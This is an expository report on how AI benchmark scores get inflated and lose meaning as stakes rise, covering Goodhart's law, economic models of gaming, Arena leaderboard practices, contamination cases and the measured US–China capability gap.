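Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Officials guarded the vote count elaborately and the census hardly at all, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, but until recently hardly any political decisions had depended on the census, so people had little reason to falsify it. Similarly, AI developers had less reason to game benchmarks before customers, investors and officials began acting on the results.

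### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once. Only the adversarial one involves another party with different goals.

The regressional variant comes from ordinary measurement error. If a score is true ability plus random noise, then anyone who picks the highest score is picking partly for luck, and the winner is usually less able than its score indicates. For example, suppose ability has a variance of 100 across models, noise has a variance of 25, and both are normally distributed. A model that scores 20 points above the mean then has an expected ability only 20 × 100/125 = 16 points above the mean. A new model that ranks first on a test of a few dozen tasks probably has a smaller lead in ability than in score. *Embedded Agency*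 (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because a reader who knows how noisy the test is can make the same correction.

The correction is less reliable when errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors in a measure do only mild damage. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme ability, the correlation between measure and goal can turn negative among the top scores. A model at the top is then more likely to have benefited from a huge error than to be exceptionally able. Leaked benchmark answers could cause such errors, since they can lift a mediocre model to first place.

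In the extremal variant, a relationship holds in the range where people first observed it and fails outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Benchmarks have a similar limit at 100 percent. If a test's answer key is wrong for 3 percent of questions, and the best US model scores 97 percent and the best Chinese model 96, the test can still separate both from weak models but cannot show whether the US model is slightly or vastly better. A lag calculated from these scores would be close to zero in either case.

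Causal failures happen when people act on a correlation without understanding what produces it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training models to score well with an automated judge, uses answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. A developer that trains its model to write at length will get longer answers, but not more informative ones. If voters on Arena also associate length with quality, the model will rise in the ranking, and the developer may sincerely believe the model has improved.

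An adversarial failure could occur when a developer knows that officials will consult a test score before deciding on export licences. The developer might train on the test questions, or it could exploit the random error in the test's scores. For example, a laboratory with ten equally able models could submit only the one that scored best. Luck that would otherwise help some laboratories and hurt others would then favour this one.

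Officials can cause such failures by offering rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A ministry that paid laboratories for every first place on a leaderboard might get many first places but little other benefit.

### How higher stakes drown out ability

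In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik model what happens to a measure as the reward for a high value grows. They assume that people differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can raise the number. They call the second quality gaming ability, which can include skill at manipulation and willingness to cheat. An observer who sees a high number cannot tell how much of it comes from each quality.

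A simplified version of the model shows the effect. A developer's true level, n, is the score it would report if nothing depended on it, and a is the score it does report. Its gaming ability is g, and the stakes, s, are what each extra reported point is worth to it. The developer gains s·a from its report and loses (a − n)²/(2g) by exaggerating, in engineers' time or in the risk of exposure. Because the loss rises with the square of the exaggeration, the twentieth false point adds much more to it than the first. A higher g reduces the loss from every false point.

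The developer keeps inflating its score until one more point would cost as much as it brings in. An extra point brings in s and costs (a − n)/g, so the developer stops where (a − n)/g = s, which gives

a = n + s·g.

Each developer therefore adds s·g points to its true level. If true level and gaming ability are independent, the variance of the reports is Var(n) + s²·Var(g), and the share of it that reflects true level is

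Var(n) / (Var(n) + s²·Var(g)).

The table below uses Var(n) = 100 and Var(g) = 25. A Var(n) of 100 means that true levels typically differ from the average by about 10 points.

| Stakes (s) | Variance of reported scores | Share reflecting true level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 125 | 80% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% |
| 4 | 500 | 20% |

Doubling the stakes quadruples the variance from gaming. At s = 4, differences in scores mostly reflect skill at gaming. These variances are invented, so they show only the direction of the effect. The next section covers researchers' measurements of score inflation.

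Frankel and Kartik also found that showing the same behaviour to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If only software buyers read a leaderboard and the stakes are 1, 80 percent of the variation in its scores reflects ability. If export officials start reading it too and the stakes rise to 2, that share falls to 50 percent for the buyers as well, although the buyers and the tests have not changed.

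### When inflation spoils a comparison

The formula contains the variance of gaming ability, not its average. If every developer has the same g, Var(g) is zero and the share stays at 100 percent however high the stakes are. Every score is then too high by the same amount, and a reader who knows that amount can subtract it.

Suppose laboratory A has a true level of 70 and laboratory B has 60. At s = 2, if both have a gaming ability of 5, they report 80 and 70, and the gap is still 10 points. But if A's gaming ability is 1 and B's is 8, they report 72 and 76, and the weaker laboratory appears to be ahead. At s = 1, they would have reported 71 and 68, in the right order. The order flips once s × (8 − 1) is more than the true gap of 10. A comparison that was reliable when only engineers cared about it can therefore fail when governments start to care, even if neither laboratory has become better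 at gaming.

Inflating every model's score equally still does harm when someone needs to know what a model can actually do, rather than how it compares with other models. Ten extra points would mislead an official who wants to know whether a model could break into a power company's network, even if every other model had them too.

A lag measured in months can also be wrong when everyone games equally well, because it compares models from different dates. Suppose the leader reached a true level of 60 eight months ago and has gained a point a month since. Both countries' developers have a gaming ability of 5, but the stakes recently rose from 1 to 2, so gaming now adds 10 points to a reported score instead of 5. The follower has just reached a true level of 60 and reports 70. The leader first reported 70 three months ago, before the stakes rose, when its true level was 65. The measured lag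 is therefore three months, although the true lag is eight.

The simplified formula also assumes that true level and gaming ability are independent. Frankel and Kartik's follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), allows them to be correlated. With the variances above and s = 2, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of information from 50 to 75 percent, because more capable developers then tend to inflate more, and their scores still stand out. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 25 percent. In AI, the correlation could plausibly be negative, since a developer that has fallen behind may have the most to gain from gaming, or positive, since leading laboratories have more staff and computing power to devote to raising a score.

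### When scores stay informative

Higher stakes do little damage if gaming is hard for everyone. Making exaggeration twice as hard halves every developer's g, which cuts Var(g) to a quarter. At s = 2, this raises the share of information retained from 50 to 80 percent, the same improvement as halving the stakes.

Scores can reveal ability perfectly, even if they are all inflated, as long as ability is the only thing that makes a high score easier to get. Frankel and Kartik point out that in standard signaling models, stronger parties find each additional step easier, so they go further than weaker ones. Each level of ability then leads to a different score, and an observer can work backwards from score to ability. In their own model, developers also differ in how skilled they are at gaming, so a weak developer who games well can get the same score as a strong, honest one.

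Observers who know about gaming can also discount what they see, and this helps in two ways. They are less misled by a given score, and developers gain less by inflating it. Let observers raise their estimate of a developer by only β points for each extra reported point. An extra point is then worth s·β to the developer, so it adds s·β·g to its score instead of s·g. The correct β is the share of the remaining variation that reflects true level, so at s = 2 it has to satisfy

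β = 100 / (100 + 2² × β² × 25) = 1 / (1 + β²),

which gives β ≈ 0.68. The share of information is therefore 68 percent, against 50 percent when observers take reports at face value. At s = 4 discounting raises it from 20 to 50 percent.

Even correct discounting, then, does not recover all the lost information. Observers know how much developers inflate their scores on average, but they would need to know how much each developer does so to remove the problem. Giving scores even less weight than correct discounting implies can help further, and is covered in the later discussion of how to make indicators harder to game.

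The argument also weakens if the effort to raise a score improves real ability. A developer that trains its model on thousands of new programming problems to score higher on a coding benchmark may end up with a model that programs better. One way to check is to test the model on similar problems that the developer has never seen. If it does better on those than it did before the training, at least part of the gain was real.

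Some observers may also want to know how well someone can game a measure. Frankel and Kartik note that a college might value a student's skill at preparing for tests, since later courses also have tests. A government might likewise learn something from a laboratory's success in tuning a model to a benchmark, because tuning takes skilled engineers and spare computing power. If the government cares enough about those resources, higher stakes can make the score more useful to it.

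### The work that nobody scores

A score can also mislead when nobody exaggerates and the measured ability is real, because work on measured tasks may take effort away from unmeasured ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in writing and speaking.

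Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that critics of teacher bonuses tied to test scores could be right even if the test measured basic skills without error. If an hour of test drill earns a bonus and an hour spent encouraging curiosity earns nothing, teachers who respond to the bonus will move hours to the drill. When the two kinds of work compete directly for the same time, and the unmeasured kind is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This result assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom used it to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure. A builder in a hurry might neglect the details.

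AI laboratories face a similar choice about how to use their engineers and chips. Coding and mathematics are easy to score automatically, but a model's reliability over months of use in a hospital, or its performance in a language with few written texts, is harder to score. A laboratory under pressure to top the rankings could make real progress in coding and mathematics while neglecting the rest. A foreign government that treated the laboratory's scores as a measure of general ability would then overestimate that ability, even though every score was accurate.

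How much the unmeasured work is neglected depends on whether the tasks compete or help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured task works better when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, training in mathematics might also improve a model's reasoning about medicine, which would reduce the neglect. A government worried about the neglected work could stop rewarding high scores itself, but it could not put laboratories on the equivalent of a fixed wage, because customers and investors would still reward high scores.

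## How benchmark scores are inflated

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without improving the model. It can enter many versions and publish the best result, train on the test questions, report only the tests that went well, or give its own model more attempts or better tools than rival models had. Some of these practices involve no dishonesty, and a company may do them without noticing. Researchers have measured the effects of a few, while the evidence for others comes from individual cases.

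### Publishing the best of many variants

A company about to release a model usually has several versions of it, trained with slightly different data or settings. Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, lets companies enter these versions anonymously before release. Only the version the company releases gets a public score.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used this option. They gathered records of 2 million Arena comparisons, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify the private versions, they collected another 5,800 battles in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Many answered that they were Llama, trained by Meta.

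Meta had 27 private model variants on Arena's main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers who reported these counts had a stake in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely.

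Entering many variants helps even if they are identical, because random error in the voting lifts some above their true level. A single copy has a 16 percent chance of scoring more than one standard deviation above its true level. With ten copies, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82 percent.

The same reasoning gives the median best score. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one copy scores less than x standard deviations above the mean. All ten copies score below that level with probability Φ(x)¹⁰. This probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which corresponds to x = 1.5. The mean best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations.

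According to Singh and colleagues, the standard deviation of this error after n votes is about 347/√n Arena points. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points, which gives the following gains from luck alone.

| Identical copies entered | Average of the best score, in standard deviations above the true level | Gain in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
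| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A ten-point advantage means that users would prefer the model to an equally good rival about 51.4 percent of the time. This is a small advantage, but it can change the ranking when several models have similar scores.

The study became known for a much larger gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which appears in its summary of findings. Its description of the simulation instead reports about 50 points from 20 variants. Both gains are far larger than luck can produce, because the simulated variants really differed in how much users liked them. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27.

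LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected to this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the researchers had picked the spread between variants arbitrarily and that nothing in Arena's data supported it. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new users voted. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that choosing the best of several different models is not a distortion, because helping to select the best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

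To separate real improvement from luck, suppose the variants' true Arena levels have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues' illustrative value, and the random error has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, as before. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²) = 21 points, and the best of ten variants would score about 32 points above average. About 29 of those points reflect a version that users like more, and only 3 are luck.

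So LMArena was right that most of a large gain would survive further voting. But those 29 points measure popularity with Arena's users, who may like a version for its tone or layout. A rival that entered only one version gets none of those points, even if it could have found an equally popular variant by trying ten. Companies that test many variants have more of what Frankel and Kartik call gaming ability, so the ranking depends partly on who did the most testing.

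Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the scores were not evidence of a real difference, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company free to choose which score to publish could still have published the higher one.

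The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had performed about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so users probably preferred the higher-scoring version. But the experiment covered only two versions of one model, so it cannot show how far apart the scores of Meta's 27 variants were.

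Singh and colleagues also called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena said that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that an earlier reply from LMArena had not addressed companies' ability to enter dozens of models and hide every score but the best, which he considered the main problem. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted on it.

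### The two versions of Llama 4

Meta went further than picking its best variant by advertising the score of a different version from the one people could download. When it released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, one of the models in the series. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited that score to "an experimental chat version".

The experimental version of Llama 4 was second on LMArena's leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it fell to fifth when LMArena corrected for length and formatting. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please voters. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked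 32nd by 12 April.

The drop from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Still, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its ranking got a model that had not earned that ranking. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed early complaints about uneven quality on initial problems in the services running the model. He denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test sets.

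A fuller admission came in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quoted him as saying the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

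LeCun had little to do with building Llama 4, so his account is partly second-hand, and he was leaving Meta on poor terms. But he was one of the company's most senior scientists, and his account matches what LMArena had found. This makes Llama 4 one of the best-documented cases of gaming by a major developer. Nothing in the case suggests that Meta was trying to influence a government.

### Training on the test

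Researchers call it contamination when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, which can let the model answer from memory. Contamination can be deliberate, but much of it happens because developers train on huge collections of public text and code, and many benchmarks are made from the same material.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can repair 500 real faults in open-source Python software, using automated tests to check each repair. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older collection, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons.

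Many of the benchmark's problems were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one problem, the tests rejected any repair that did not contain a function called get_annotation, but that name did not appear in the instructions.

That amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent. A model could get well past 84 percent only by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the answers.

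The second reason was that models had already seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the instructions did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added such a parameter around version 4.1. On a 500-task test, 31 tasks account for about 6 percentage points, which is how much the best score had risen in the previous six months.

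OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 rounds to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the wording or the official solution of at least some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a task's identification number.

These examples prove that contamination happened but not how much it raised each company's scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, and it did not test any Chinese models. A government therefore could not use the audit to correct the gap between US and Chinese scores.

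Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its own checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Leading models scored about 23 percent on Pro when it came out, compared with more than 70 percent on Verified. Memorization does not explain the whole difference, because Pro's designers also made its tasks longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) acknowledge in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all circumstances.

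An experiment can avoid that uncertainty by controlling what goes into the training data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and had GPT-4o judge the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

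| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. The copies had trained on questions like those in the test, though not necessarily the same ones, so the experiment measures a milder form of contamination than memorizing answers. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of questions, so the real leaderboard would not necessarily show an equal gain. The training may also have taught the model something useful that MMLU could not detect, since people who ask questions like those on Arena would presumably prefer its new answers.

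Developers can practise for Arena in this way because its users' questions recur. About 7 percent of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. A company whose models appear often on the site sees more of these questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. Since Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, this could have favoured US companies in the Arena ratings behind Stanford's 2.7 percent gap, though nobody has measured whether it did.

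### Choosing which results to show

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate scores by publishing only the best ones. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good on average, but the gap between them on any single benchmark has a standard deviation of 4 points. The developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the three best results. The top three of ten random draws average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the new model appears to lead by 4.3 points. Repeating those three tests would not expose the selection, because the scores would be the same.

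Reporting only the best results from many tests inflates scores in the same way as reporting only the best of ten variants. It is harder to detect because developers rarely reveal which tests they ran and left out. The next section covers DeepSeek's selection of tests for V4 and a government's evaluation of the model on a wider set.

Old benchmarks can also make a weaker model look stronger than it is. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collects published results for models from India, where the government funds domestic developers, hoping to rely less on foreign AI. Agarwal is a senior Indian official. The strongest Indian model, Sarvam-105B, scores 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The leading foreign developers have stopped reporting these tests because nearly every strong model does well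 on them, so the scores can look world-class without showing that Sarvam-105B matches the best models.

Sarvam-105B falls well behind on benchmarks that the leading developers still use. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it scores 78.7, while the best US model in the comparison scores 94.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the scores are 11.2 and 64.7 when models can use tools such as web search. Sarvam AI published its low scores along with its high ones, but a minister or newspaper that quoted only the MMLU result would be reporting them selectively.

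Most of the other Indian groups have published no results to select from. The government supports 12 organisations, and Agarwal and Jain found no standard results for ten of them in the eight fields they surveyed. They warned against reading this as a lack of ability, because a group may not have finished or tested its model. A group could also have withheld disappointing results, and outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

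### More attempts and better tools

A benchmark score also depends on how the tester runs the model. A coding model, for example, works through an agent program that lets it open files, run tests and try again. A better agent can raise the score without any change to the model. If a developer builds a better agent for its own model than the one used to test a rival's, part of the difference in scores comes from the agent.

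One remedy is to test every model with the same program. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes such a test, in which the SWE-bench team ran the current models with a single simple agent. Using the same program makes the comparison fairer but may understate what a model can do with tools designed for it.

A benchmark score can also depend on which answer formats the grader accepts. When the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis first scored Meta's Llama 4 Scout, it did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". After it began to accept them, Scout's score on the firm's composite index rose from 36 to 43, while its sister model Maverick gained only one point. Scout's first score had been too low because of the firm's grading rule, and no one had gamed the test.

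Extra attempts can have a larger effect. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a problem has an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. Its score rises that much only if something reliably picks out the correct answer, and in practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent. Making several attempts is a legitimate way to build a product, but comparing the result with a rival's first attempt is misleading unless the developer clearly discloses the difference.

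The dispute over K2 Think involved both extra attempts and contamination. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati technology company G42 launched this reasoning system on 9 September 2025. MBZUAI (2025) announced that the 32-billion-parameter system outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times its size. The technical report, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), likewise said that the system matched or surpassed much larger models.

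K2-Think is built on Qwen2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the *K2-Think* paper, the system generates three answers to each problem and selects the best. It averaged 67.99 percent across four sets of mathematics problems, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1.

Researchers at ETH Zurich published a critique the same month, reporting that at least 87 of the 173 problems in the largest set, Omni-MATH-Hard, were in K2 Think's training data. They also objected that K2 Think had three attempts and help from a second model, while its rivals had one attempt and no help.

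The developers' averaging method made the overlap more serious. They counted every problem equally, and the other three sets have only 30 problems each, so Omni-MATH-Hard supplied 173 of the 263 problems. K2 Think had probably seen 87 of the 263, about a third of the problems behind the headline score. It might have solved many of those anyway, so its score on new problems is unknown, but the overlap makes its claimed lead over the larger models unreliable.

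K2 Think was also a matter of national prestige, and its successor was even more so. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) described the new model as "fully sovereign" and included a benchmark chart that coloured each competitor by country of origin. A press release from MBZUAI (2026) called the launch a major milestone for the United Arab Emirates' technological sovereignty. The new version uses the university's own base model instead of Alibaba's, and the developers released its training data as well as its parameters. Outsiders can therefore search that data for test questions, which they cannot do with most leading models.

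### Whether one country's developers inflate more

If US and Chinese developers inflated their scores equally, the gap between the two countries' scores could still be about right. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, looked for a difference in inflation by comparing developers' reported scores with those that independent testers obtained for the same model on the same benchmark. Its March 2026 data covered 447 models but allowed only 194 such comparisons, on 15 benchmarks.

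Developers' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent testers' scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it may not come from gaming, though, because independent testers sometimes run a model badly, as Artificial Analysis did with Scout.

Inflation could also be greater than 5 points. Repeating a test exposes extra attempts and special tools, but a model that has memorized the answers will do well no matter who runs the test. Repeating it also can't reveal the unflattering benchmarks that a developer left out.

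SPAR found no statistically significant difference in over-reporting between US and Chinese developers (p = 0.29). If the two groups over-reported equally, random variation would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 29 percent of the time. This does not mean that the groups are probably equal, because a small or noisy sample can easily miss a real difference.

A rough calculation shows how large a difference between the two countries could have gone undetected. The confidence interval implies that the average has a standard error of 0.78 points, so individual comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.78 × √194, or about 10.8. If half the comparisons came from each country, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 10.8 × √(1/97 + 1/97), or about 1.55 points. A p-value of 0.29 corresponds to 1.06 standard errors, so one country's developers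 would have over-reported by about 1.6 points more than the other's in this sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference would run from 1.4 points in the opposite direction to 4.7 in the same direction.

The results are therefore compatible with equal inflation or with one side inflating its scores by almost 5 points more than the other. SPAR put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the method, so an undetected difference of almost 5 points in inflation could account for much of the measured gap or make it smaller than the true one. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats all 194 comparisons as independent, and several may involve the same model or developer.

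Showing that the two groups are about equal requires a different test. The researchers would first choose the largest difference they consider negligible, say 2 points, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. With this much variation, they would need more than 300 comparisons even if the observed difference were zero.

SPAR's data contain no clear sign that Chinese developers' claims are uniquely untrustworthy, which undercuts a common assumption. But even if the average difference between reported and independent scores were proven equal for the two countries, it would not be safe to compare one US model with one Chinese model using their developers' figures. That difference varied by about 11 points from one comparison to the next, more than any of SPAR's estimates of the gap between the countries.

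## How the choice of tests changes the measured US–China gap

The best-documented dispute over which tests to use concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind US models, but calculated a lag of only two months when it used DeepSeek's own figures. DeepSeek's written claim differed from both estimates.

### What DeepSeek claimed

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek compared its V4 model, at its highest reasoning setting, with the leading US systems. On standard reasoning benchmarks, V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

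That estimate covered only reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that V4 still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge. It also ranked V4 slightly below the best closed models on public tests of agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

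CAISI calculated the two-month figure. It judged that DeepSeek's published scores put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and counted back to the release of those models. DeepSeek itself stated a longer lag, which differs from CAISI's own estimate by two to five months, not six.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests, whose questions developers should not have been able to train on. One was PortBench, a test CAISI built in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

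To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it.

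A model's odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so the better model has the same advantage in odds on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points means a tenfold difference in odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)).

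How large that advantage looks in percentage points depends on the task. The chances for V4 in this table are invented.

| Task | V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance, at 14 times the odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Hard | 2% | 22% | 20 points |
| Average of the three | 49% | 72% | 23 points |

The same two models would score almost equally on a benchmark of easy tasks but very differently on one of medium tasks. Mixing tasks of different difficulty also hides part of the stronger model's advantage. The averages of 49 and 72 percent imply that its odds of success are only 2.6 times as high, although the true ratio on each task is 14.

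Finally, CAISI converts points into months by fitting a straight line to the scores of each country's frontier models over time and measuring how many months separate the lines. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, while GPT-5.5 was new. So the US frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month.

CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals only half a month at that pace. But it accounts for chance variation on the tests CAISI used, not for the different score that other tests might have produced.

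### Where V4 was level and where it was behind

CAISI's results for V4 and three US models, in percent, show how much depends on the selection.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
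| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 scored close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics but far behind it on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles. The mathematics results are weak evidence about the gap because all four models scored 90 percent or more. FrontierScience is better evidence because no model came near the maximum, and V4 was only 5 points behind on it.

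This table can support either side's answer, depending on which tests are counted. On the six benchmarks other than PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, V4 averages 88 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87. Since Opus 4.6 was about two months old, those six results suggest the same short lag that CAISI derived from DeepSeek's figures. On the other three, V4 averages 41 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56.

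The measured gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each field equal weight and divided that weight equally among the field's benchmarks. Averaging the nine scores this way puts V4 20 points behind GPT-5.5. If every benchmark counts equally instead, the gap is 14 points, because the three mathematics tests then make up a third of the average rather than a fifth. Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, the gap falls to 4 points. CAISI's actual estimate uses a more sophisticated method than averaging, but it also depends on a decision about how much mathematics should count relative to hacking.

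PortBench may simply be harder than SWE-bench Verified. V4 scored 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 44 percent on PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, showed almost the same drop, from 73 percent to 41. The similar drops make contamination a less likely explanation for V4's lower score, even though SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. The widest US–China gap was also on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive, though that result is less solid than the others because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated its full score of 32 percent from them.

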